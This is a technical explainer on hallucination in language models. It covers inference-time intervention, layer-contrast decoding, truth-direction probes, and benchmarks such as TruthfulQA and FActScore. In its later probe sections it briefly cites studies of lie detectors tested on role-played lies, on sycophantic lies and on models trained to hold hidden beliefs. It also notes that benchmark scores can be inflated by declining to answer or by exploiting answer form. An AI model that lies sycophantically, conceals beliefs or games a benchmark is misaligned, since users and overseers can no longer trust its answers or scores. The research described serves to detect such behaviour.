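# Activation steering and layer-contrast decoding against hallucination, compared with fine-tuning

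## Hallucination, the layers of a transformer, and the tests of factual accuracy

Activation steering and layer-contrast decoding are two families of methods for reducing a language model's false statements without retraining it. Activation steering changes numbers inside the model while it generates text. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually shortened to ITI. Layer-contrast decoding leaves the inside of the model alone and changes how words are chosen from its predictions, favouring those whose probability rises between an early stage of the computation and the last one. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version. Both families rest on the conjecture that a model often carries information about the right answer when it produces a wrong one. The main alternative is fine-tuning,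 further training that changes the model itself to make factual answers more likely.

### Three causes of a false answer

A hallucination is a fluent but factually false statement by a model. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *HACK*, but much of the literature uses it more broadly. For instance, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also counts text that contradicts itself or lacks support in the available evidence. Text that departs from a document the user supplied is usually called *unfaithful*. This is a separate fault, since a summary can misreport its source and still be true.

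False answers have at least three causes, which call for different remedies. The simplest is that the model never learned the fact. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives an example from arithmetic, in which GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, answered that 1241 times 123 is 14,812. The correct product is 152,643.

A model can also learn falsehoods from its training text, because people wrote that text and people repeat misconceptions. A model that imitates the text well will repeat them too. GPT-3, for example, answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an *imitative falsehood*, a false statement that has high likelihood on the training data. More training on the same sort of text should improve a model's arithmetic but, if anything, make it more likely to repeat misconceptions.

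The remaining cause is failed recall, in which the model encodes the right answer but outputs something else. In this literature, a model "knows" a fact, roughly, if some way of questioning it or reading its internals reliably retrieves that fact. Simhi and colleagues used this idea to sort the errors that three open models of seven to nine billion parameters made on trivia questions. When a model consistently failed under direct prompts, they attributed the error to missing knowledge. When it consistently succeeded, they changed the prompt while keeping its meaning, and counted any wrong answers that resulted as errors made despite knowledge. Steering the activations reduced errors made despite knowledge by as much as 22%, and errors from missing knowledge by less than 8%.

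We would expect this difference if steering cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. But steering failed to correct most of the errors even in the favourable group, so it often doesn't elicit an answer that the model has.

Two studies suggest that failed recall is common. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared rankings of candidate answers based on a model's internal state with rankings based on its visible outputs. Across three models, the internal rankings were more accurate, by an average relative gap of 40%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used only outputs, 4 million of them from 13 models, and estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark. Many errors that earlier work blamed on missing knowledge were failures to recall a stored fact. This favours any method aimed at recall, including a rival that needs no access to activations. Letting a model write out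 its reasoning before it answers recovered a substantial fraction of the lost facts.

*Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) recommends different remedies depending on what the model has learned. If the model has not learned the answer, outside documents or more training can help. If the right answer is one of several candidates and none is clearly the most likely, the model should abstain. An intervention on the model's internals might bring out the right answer only if the model has already learned it, because such an intervention rearranges existing information without adding any about the world.

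Learned falsehoods and failed recall can overlap. Text on the web contains both the claim about knuckles and its refutation, so a model may well have absorbed both but still output the popular version. This overlap matters because an internal intervention can draw on the refutation only if the model has absorbed it.

### One token through a transformer

The correct continuation of "The capital of Washington State is" is "Olympia", and "Seattle" is a likely mistake. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, called its *embedding*. At each position, the embedding is the initial value of the *residual stream*, a vector to which each layer adds its output. LLaMA-7B, the Meta model used in much of the early work, has 32 layers.

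Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of *attention heads*, parallel units that move information between tokens. In the notation of Li and colleagues, a stream vector $x_l$ at layer $l$ becomes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \, \mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l).$$

Here $P_l^h$ projects the stream into the small space of head $h$, $\mathrm{Att}$ mixes in information from the other tokens, and $Q_l^h$ projects the result back up so that it can be added to the stream. In the example, attention has to carry information about "capital" and "Washington" to the last token, "is", because the model predicts the next token from that position. The second part, which the equation leaves out, is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately and also adds its output to the stream. Earlier researchers edited single facts by altering particular MLP layers,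 and Chuang and colleagues take this as a sign that factual knowledge is located in identifiable places. An *activation* is the vector that any of these parts outputs for a given token.

After the last layer, an output head turns the final vector into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

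Suppose, with invented numbers and only two possible tokens, that Seattle has a logit of 2.5 and Olympia 2.0. Softmax gives Seattle 62% and Olympia 38%. Adding 1 to Olympia's logit swaps the percentages. A small increase like this is enough when the right answer is already close behind, but not when its logit is −10.

A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the other common rules, which draw at random. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A temperature setting makes the distribution sharper or flatter before the draw. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again.

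Because layers only add to the stream, one can also apply the output head to the vector at a middle layer to get a provisional prediction, which is called *early exit*. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" stays about the same from layer to layer, while the probability of "Olympia" rises in the higher layers.

Methods against hallucination can therefore act in three places. ITI acts on the activations by adding a vector to the outputs of selected heads, between $\mathrm{Att}$ and $Q$ in the equation above. Layer-contrast decoding acts on the output distribution and rescores the tokens just before one is chosen. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the learned numbers in $P$, $Q$, the MLPs and the other components. Its forms include supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization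 (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Acting on activations or on middle layers requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers test these methods on models with downloadable weights.

A *base model* is trained only to predict text, while an *instruction-tuned model* is trained further to follow instructions. LLaMA-7B is a base model; Alpaca and Vicuna are instruction-tuned models that other groups made from it. The later post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by TruthfulQA's creators, reports that base models score substantially below chat models of the same general capability on the benchmark. If an inference-time method greatly improves a base model, ordinary instruction tuning may therefore have achieved part of the same gain.

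### TruthfulQA

Most claims about ITI and DoLa rest on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues built to provoke imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions, with a median length of nine words, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), and discarded those it consistently got right. They kept 437 questions, then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not test on the model. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. The standard is literal truth about the real world, so a statement that is true only within a tradition such as astrology counts as false.

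To check whether GPT-3's failures came from odd phrasing, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia. For example, they asked about a white cat crossing one's path instead of a black one, and about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these controls but worse on the original questions, which fits learned misconceptions much better than trouble with syntax. This pattern has since faded, and by the time of the later post the most capable models often had the highest scores.

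An independent checker disagreed with the TruthfulQA answer key on 7 of 100 sampled questions, probably in part because of haste. Lin and colleagues estimate real disagreement at 2–6% and warn that it could account for very small differences between models, so a one-point gain on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that a method helps.

The benchmark has two tracks. In the generation track the model writes an answer, and a judge gives it one score for truth and another for informativeness. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, which means that a refusal passes. Four possible answers to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" show the consequence:

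| Answer | Truth | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| You smash a mirror. | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| I have no comment. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The mirror will shatter into a million pieces. | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| You will have seven years of bad luck. | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The scores follow Lin and colleagues' scoring guide, except that the informativeness scores for the last two answers assume a judge who treats each as a full answer. "I have no comment" gets full marks for truth because it asserts nothing, but almost none for informativeness because the question has an answer and the reply doesn't help anyone find it. For an unanswerable question, such as who won a future election, the same reply earns full marks on both. Because an unhelpful reply can get full marks for truth, the product, *true\*informative*, is a more useful score than truth alone.

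GPT-3's results show that the share of true answers can be misleading on its own. With a standard prompt, 20.4% of its answers were true and 18.2% were both true and informative. A prompt that asked the model to be careful, and to answer "I have no comment" if in any doubt, raised the share of true answers to 58.1%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only to 21.4%. The human baseline was 94% true and 87% both.

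Truth and informativeness have to be combined answer by answer. For LLaMA-33B, Chuang and colleagues report that 62.5% of answers were true and 69.0% were informative. The product of these averages is 43%, but the combined score is 31.7%, because the true answers and the informative ones were largely different answers.

Human judges are expensive, so most later papers use fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, with GPT-judge scoring truth and GPT-info scoring informativeness. GPT-judge agreed with people on 90–96% of answers from model families absent from its training data, but it was less reliable on longer answers, where it tended to mark qualified statements as false.

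In the multiple-choice track the model writes nothing. The evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each reference answer as a continuation of the question, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, as *TruthFlow* (2025) spells out. *CHAIR* (2025) gives compact definitions of the three scores:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer outscores every false one.
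- MC2 is the share of probability that falls on the true answers, after scaling all candidates to sum to one.
- MC3 is the fraction of true answers that outscore every false one, averaged over questions.

Suppose a question has three true answers with scaled probabilities of 0.35 (the best answer), 0.15 and 0.05, and two false ones with 0.25 and 0.20. MC1 is 1 because 0.35 is higher than 0.25. MC2 is 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.55. MC3 is one third because only one of the three true answers has a higher probability than both false ones.

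These definitions vary between papers. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together outweigh the false ones, and MC3 as the proportion on which every true answer outranks every false one. The same question would then score 1 on MC2 and 0 on MC3. The definitions may differ only in wording, since that paper also claims to follow standard practice, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious when comparing scores across papers. Chuang and colleagues also point out that a tiny change in probability can flip a question's MC1 score from 0 to 1.

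None of the three measures what the model would write on its own. Many evaluators now also show the model all the options at once, which can let it guess from their form. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) found that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the question.

### FACTOR and FActScore

TruthfulQA covers short answers to trick questions. To test ordinary factual prose, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, built FACTOR from existing documents. Each item has the opening of a text, the true next sentence, and three false variants of that sentence, which an OpenAI model produced and automatic filters screened. One item concerns a man who became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985; in the variants, the date is 1987, he declines the post, or some other detail is changed. The model scores a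 point if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token. TruthfulQA sums log-probabilities instead, which penalizes longer answers. Guessing would score 25%. There are 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from Reuters news and 236 from expert answers, and the best models in the original test scored 58.0%, 68.1% and 55.9% respectively. Because the false variants differ from the truth by only a few words, fluency is little help in identifying the true sentence. FACTOR still measures a preference among given sentences, but a manual check of about 1,200 generated completions supported it as a predictor of how factual a model's own text is.

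FActScore examines text that the model wrote itself. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies, split each into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information apiece, and checked every statement against Wikipedia. If a biography contains $n$ such statements and Wikipedia bears out $s$ of them, its score is

$$\frac{s}{n},$$

and the model's score is the average of this fraction over the prompts that it actually answers. A biography with two supported statements out of three gets 66.7%, where a test of the whole text would simply mark it wrong. Human annotators gave the ChatGPT of early 2023 a score of 58.3%, falling from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. The formula counts a date of birth and a minor award equally, as *OpenFActScore* (2025) also notes in describing its assumptions. It measures precision and ignores recall,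 so a model can raise its score by writing less, or by declining to write about people of whom it has learned little. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests. This is TruthfulQA's "no comment" problem again, without an informativeness score to catch it.

### Where the two families came from

Both families grew out of attempts to control the tone or topic of generated text. Li and colleagues trace the idea of altering activations to plug-and-play methods from 2019 onwards. These methods kept the language model fixed and used a separate signal, such as a small sentiment classifier, to push the generated text towards a desired attribute. They required repeated forward and backward passes through the network. Steering vectors avoided most of this computation. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues extracted vectors from a pretrained model that changed its output when added to its hidden states, and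 in 2023 Turner and colleagues applied the approach to larger models, calling it activation engineering. Such vectors were mainly used to control style until ITI applied the technique to truth, using a vector computed once from labelled answers and added at every step.

The ancestors of layer contrast compare two models. DExperts, a method for removing toxic language, favoured tokens that a well-behaved "expert" model found likely and a badly behaved "anti-expert" found unlikely. In 2022 Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues took two ordinary models of different sizes and subtracted the log-probabilities of the small one from those of the large one, on the reasoning that what both predict is mostly generic and what only the large one predicts is worth having. Wang and colleagues write the general form of such contrastive decoding as

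$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z^+ + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big),$$

with $z^+$ for the logits to follow, $z^-$ for those to move away from, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the contrast.

The two-model version has a mixed record against hallucination. When Chuang and colleagues contrasted LLaMA-33B with LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, the share of true answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, but refusals rose from 38.1% to 62.7%, and true\*informative rose only from 31.7% to 36.7%. The method also requires running a second model. DoLa avoids this by subtracting the predictions of an earlier layer of the same network.

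## Finding a direction for truth in a model's activations

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations, so researchers first need to find a suitable vector. ITI finds candidates by *probing*. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the text, in this case whether an answer is true. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations carry information about truth, and the probe's weights give a *truthfulness direction*, a vector in activation space along which true and false statements tend to separate. Researchers disagree about whether such a direction represents truth or something that was merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

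### One probe for every attention head

Li and colleagues took their training data from TruthfulQA, which has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question. They paired each question with each of its answers, which gave 5,918 pairs labeled true or false. They ran every pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded each attention head's output at the last token, where the head can draw on the whole question and answer. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so one pair yields 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers.

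For each head they trained a separate probe of the form

$$p_\theta(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each number in the head's output $x$ by a weight in $\theta$, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is true. Li and colleagues trained the probe on a random four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest.

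The probe did no better than chance on many heads. The best probe, on head 18 of layer 14, classified 83.3% of the pairs correctly. The useful heads were mostly in the early to middle layers, and only a few stood out in any one layer. A single probe on all the heads reached 84.4%, barely more than the best head alone. Li and colleagues put chance at 50%, but false answers outnumber true ones in this data, so labelling everything false would score about 56%.

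They also trained a second probe on the same head, with its weights constrained to be perpendicular to those of the first, and it still did better than chance. So even within one head, any single direction captures only part of the information about truth.

Li and colleagues motivate ITI with a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probe and that of LLaMA-7B's own answers on TruthfulQA, which they take as a sign that the middle layers contain information that doesn't reach the output. Part of the gap, however, arises because the two numbers measure different tasks. The probe sorts finished answers into two classes after training on thousands of labelled examples, while the model has to produce an answer without any training on the benchmark. Similarly, a person who couldn't recall the capital of Washington State may still recognize "Olympia" as the right answer.

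### Three ways to compute the direction

The obvious candidate is the weight vector of the probe. Write $h_i$ for the activation on example $i$, and $y_i$ for its label, 1 if true and 0 if false. Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the labels most probable:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{lr}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top h_i)\big) \Big].$$

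Geometrically, the probe puts a flat boundary, a *hyperplane*, between the true and the false examples, and $\theta_{\mathrm{lr}}$ is perpendicular to it.

The second method needs no optimization. One averages the activations of the true examples, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{mm}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

Li and colleagues call steering along this vector *mass mean shift*.

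Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does without truth labels. It uses pairs of statements that cannot both be true, such as a sentence $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trains a probe $p$ to minimize

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

averaged over the pairs. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the lazy solution of giving 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 cost only 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25. Swapping the outputs leaves the loss unchanged, so the resulting direction may just as well point towards falsehood. When Li and colleagues tried CCS for steering, they used labels to settle which way it pointed, and also to form the pairs, each from a true and a false answer to the same question.

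### The test of negation

Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth and changes almost nothing else, so it is a good first test of whether a probe detects truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied this test to probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The probes were small multilayer neural networks, following a design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. After training on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, they correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts, a topic not included in the training data. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is below chance. A probe unaffected by "not" would have scored about 18%, because all its correct classifications would have become incorrect. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements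 about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%.

CCS did no better. Its probes reached only 50–57% accuracy despite a low loss, and 50% is the lowest possible score because the sign of a CCS probe is arbitrary. On the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss regardless of which sentences are true.

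Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, got a much more favourable result with cleaner data. They wrote simple statements from templates ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), with negated versions, and trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They took particular care to separate truth from plausibility. For plain statements about cities, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that the 70B model assigns to it is 0.85. For the negated statements it is −0.63, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. A probe for plausible text should therefore fail on datasets of negated statements, and probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on non-factual text with probable or improbable endings did worse than chance on several of them.

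Their truth probes generalized far better in the two larger models. In those models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meaning of Spanish words, with all three methods of finding the direction. Training on statements together with their opposites helped, partly because a probe can otherwise learn a feature such as close association, which correlates with truth in "Paris is in France" but with falsehood when the sentence contains "not". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar 2024 finding that training on affirmative statements alone yields a mixture of a general truth direction and one that depends on whether the statement is negated, and that adding negated statements separates the two.

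Probes' trouble with negation therefore looks like a repairable fault in how researchers train them. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) confirm this. They trained new probes on negated statements and found that true and false ones were as easy to tell apart as before. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes for Llama-3.1-8B trained on simple statements also worked on compounds with "and" and, less well, on compounds with "or".

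Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection is harder to fix with more data. A probe learns to predict labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they can establish. Among those statements, the true ones are also "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online", so the probe may learn one of these properties instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using their uncontroversial statements. This matters for hallucination because steering along a direction for common belief would push a model towards the misconceptions collected in TruthfulQA.

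### Other tasks and other wordings

A direction learned from TruthfulQA may not work on other datasets, even though TruthfulQA separates truth from popularity. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic probe on the outputs of selected attention heads in LLaMA2-7b-chat, using only TruthfulQA. The probe scored 82.3% on held-out TruthfulQA examples but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets of trivia questions, summaries and sentence completions. The difference-in-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct scored 63.3% on the same eight datasets.

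This counts against the idea that ITI, which learns its directions from TruthfulQA, has found truth in general. One possible explanation is the style of the answers. TurnTrout's decision tree did well using only the form of the options. A probe judges one answer at a time, so the two results are not directly comparable, but similar cues could account for part of the probe's 83.3% accuracy.

Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on kinds the probe had not seen. Average accuracy rose to 69.2% for the logistic probe and 70.5% for difference in means, against 64.8% for asking the model. The variety of datasets mattered far more than their size, since ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800. The difference-in-means probe reached 77.1% on Mistral-7b, but on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 chat model it beat asking by only 1.2 points, 73.9% to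 72.7%. Liu and colleagues interpret these results as support for a universal truthfulness hyperplane. The results do show a shared component, but a modest one, since the probes still misclassify about three statements in ten on the 7B chat model.

Fine-tuning the whole model to judge truth did better, at 77.7%. The logistic probe fitted to the original model also improved when applied to the fine-tuned one, with accuracy rising from 69.2% to 75.2% without retraining. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a distinction the model already had.

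The probes described so far judged text supplied to the model. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed four Mistral and Llama 3 models on their own free-form answers, which is closer to the problem of hallucination. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores depended heavily on which token they probed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". On trivia questions, probing Mistral-7b-instruct at the answer itself instead of at the last token raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. The best score from the output probabilities alone was 0.75.

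When Orgad and colleagues tested probes across ten datasets, the probes usually did little better on a new dataset than the output logits alone, although most AUC values were above 0.5. The exceptions were mostly tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models have several skill-specific encodings of truth instead of one. Their scoring also favored transfer, because they reversed a probe's ranking if it put wrong answers above right ones on a new dataset. That is reasonable when testing whether activations contain information about truth, but steering along such a probe's direction would make answers worse.

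The same work has some of the best evidence that models fail to use information they have. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers per question from Mistral-7b-instruct and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30–40 points on some kinds of trivia question, including those the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. This method selects among finished answers, so it works only if at least one of them is correct. Still, the probe could not do this unless the activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones where the model's own preferences did not.

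None of these transfer tests shows whether the failure lies in the probe or in the model. Haller and colleagues separated the two by training a new probe for each kind of altered statement, so a low score means that true and false statements have become harder to tell apart in the model itself. Across ten models and four datasets, they added typos and stray punctuation, reversed word order in the style of Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was at least 0.96 on simple statements, but separation declined as the text became less like the model's training data. It declined just as fast for questions that the model answers correctly in the usual format. Translation also reduced separation, even though the translated text was no less predictable to the model.

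The size of the effect is uncertain. Haller and colleagues report slopes from −0.07 for a small Gemma model to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and call them standardized, but a standardized slope with a single predictor cannot be below −1. They also acknowledge that some of the alterations are unnatural. But the direction of the result is consistent enough to count against any steering vector computed from tidy benchmark sentences and applied to messy user text.

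Newer evidence is mixed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements to statements in chat format. The probes separated true from false with an AUC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, though the paper warns that they may track coherence or likelihood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well among five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. Sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, were an exception. A probe trained on another unusual form of lying had an AUC of 0.28 on the five types, meaning it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on every domain at once worked on all of them. The same model evidently contains both narrow and general truth directions, and which one a probe finds depends on its training data.

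Deliberate falsehood differs from hallucination, but testing a probe on it shows whether the probe tracks truth or features of the context that accompany it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially when true and false answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested probes on 31 models and found that they detected prompted lies better in more capable models. The same probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

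### Why an accurate probe can give a poor steering direction

Even if a probe did detect truth reliably, adding its weight vector to the activations might still be the wrong thing to do, as this invented example shows. Let activations have two coordinates, with true statements starting at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), so truth runs along the first coordinate. An unrelated feature, say sentence length, adds the same amount $s$ to both coordinates, with $s$ spread evenly between −3 and 3. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels $s$ and leaves exactly 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Logistic regression finds this solution, whose direction is (1, −1). The difference between the means is (2, 0), which lies along the truth coordinate, but classifying by that coordinate alone is wrong a third of the time.

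The ranking reverses for steering. Adding (2, 0) to a false statement's activation gives exactly the activation of a true statement of the same length. Adding (1, −1) also makes the probe classify the statement as true, but it lowers the length feature by 1. The logistic direction is good for classification because it compensates for other features, but adding it to the activations changes those features as a side effect.

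Marks and Tegmark use this argument to recommend difference in means. They also show that, with enough data and the same covariance $\Sigma$ in both classes, logistic regression converges on the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}$, which is the difference in means $\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}$ corrected for features that vary together. The correction improves classification, but $\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}$ itself is the better guess at the direction in which the model represents truth.

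To test this, they gave LLaMA-2 a statement about a Spanish word, then asked it to label the statement true or false. They added a direction to the activations around the end of the statement, because earlier experiments had shown that changing these activations alters the label. In the table, 0 means that the intervention had no effect on false statements, and 1 means that the model labelled them true as confidently as it does true statements.

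| Training statements | Logistic, 13B | Means, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Marks and Tegmark report that the truth probes classified these Spanish statements about equally well, whichever method produced the probes. The probes' effects in interventions on the 13B model differed by a factor of two to six. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate but weakened the interventions on the 13B model, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

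The direction in the last row was computed from probable and improbable text with no facts in it, yet it moved the verdict almost as much as the truth directions did. This may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on these Spanish statements. Whatever the reason, the fact that a direction changes a model's verdicts does not prove that it represents truth.

Apart from the geometric difficulty, a direction may carry accurate information that later layers never use, so pushing activations along it achieves nothing. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stocks. The investor gets excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle keeps buying based on his own forecasts. They therefore follow an earlier proposal that a pattern of activations counts as a representation only if it carries the information, the system uses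 it to do its task, and it can be wrong.

ITI is also a harder test of a direction than Marks and Tegmark's interventions, because it has to change which answer the model writes rather than a one-word verdict on a finished statement. Its probes are trained on activations at the end of a complete answer, but the steering is applied while the model is still writing. Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal right after the question, which then weakens until the model reaches the words that state the answer, so there is something to steer early on. Whether the same vector suits both points is an empirical question. Li and colleagues chose the direction by steering with each candidate, and the difference in means did best, ahead of the probe's own weights.

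## Inference-time intervention: shifting attention heads during generation

ITI uses truthfulness directions to change what a model writes. Li and colleagues pick a few dozen attention heads, compute one direction for each, and add a fixed multiple of it to the head's output every time the model produces a token. The method needs labelled answers but no training of the model itself.

### The algorithm

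The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a probe on every attention head, as described in the previous section, and rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes on held-out answers.
2. Keep the $K$ most accurate heads and leave all the others alone.
3. For each chosen head, subtract the average activation on false answers from the average on true answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $\theta$.
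4. Project the head's activations onto $\theta$ and measure their standard deviation $\sigma$, which is how much the head normally varies along that direction.
5. While the model generates, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of each chosen head at every new token.

The strength $\alpha$ is the same for all heads. It multiplies $\sigma$, so it is measured in standard deviations, and heads whose outputs vary more get a larger push. Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing $K$ and $\alpha$ and searched for values that worked. For LLaMA-7B they settled on $K = 48$, under 5% of the model's 1,024 heads, and $\alpha = 15$.

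A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, averaging (1.0, 0.5) on true answers and (0.4, −0.3) on false ones. The difference is (0.6, 0.8). Its length is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$, so it needs no rescaling and $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 15$, the shift is

$$\alpha\sigma\theta = 15 \times 0.2 \times (0.6,\, 0.8) = (1.8,\, 2.4).$$

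This moves an activation at the false average to (2.2, 2.1), well beyond the true average. The shift is 3 units long, but the two averages are only 1 unit apart, so $\alpha = 5$ would have been enough to reach the true average.

Real heads overshoot by more. If $\sigma$ covers true and false answers together, the gap between their averages increases it. With equal numbers of each, $\sigma$ is at least half the gap, so $\alpha = 15$ moves the head by at least 7.5 times the gap. (By the same reasoning, $\sigma$ in the toy example should be at least 0.5. The example uses a lower value only to keep the numbers small.) ITI therefore pushes a small number of heads far outside their usual range, rather than moving a false activation to where a true one would be. Perhaps it has to push this far because 48 heads must influence a stream to which hundreds of other components also contribute.

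### Why the change is a constant bias

In the notation for one layer's attention introduced earlier, ITI changes the update of the residual stream to

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \Big( \mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\, \sigma_l^h\, \theta_l^h \Big),$$

where the extra term is zero for heads outside the top $K$. The projection $Q_l^h$ is a matrix, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding. The extra terms can therefore move out of the bracket:

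$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\, \mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + b_l, \qquad b_l = \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\, \sigma_l^h\, \theta_l^h.$$

The vector $b_l$ does not depend on $x_l$, so it is the same for every token and every prompt. Anyone with the weights can compute it once, before the user asks a question, and store it as a *bias*, a constant that a layer adds to its output. The edited model then runs like an ordinary one, with almost no extra computation.

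Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, offers two versions of this kind for download. *honest llama 7B*, posted by jujipotle, is LLaMA-7B with the published settings built in. *honest llama2 chat 7B*, posted by ITI's first author under the username likenneth, is an edited LLaMA-2 model of the same size.

A stored bias acts on every token the model reads, including those of the question, while a shift applied during generation can skip the prompt. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a worked example from the company's steering toolkit, steers only the tokens after the prompt.

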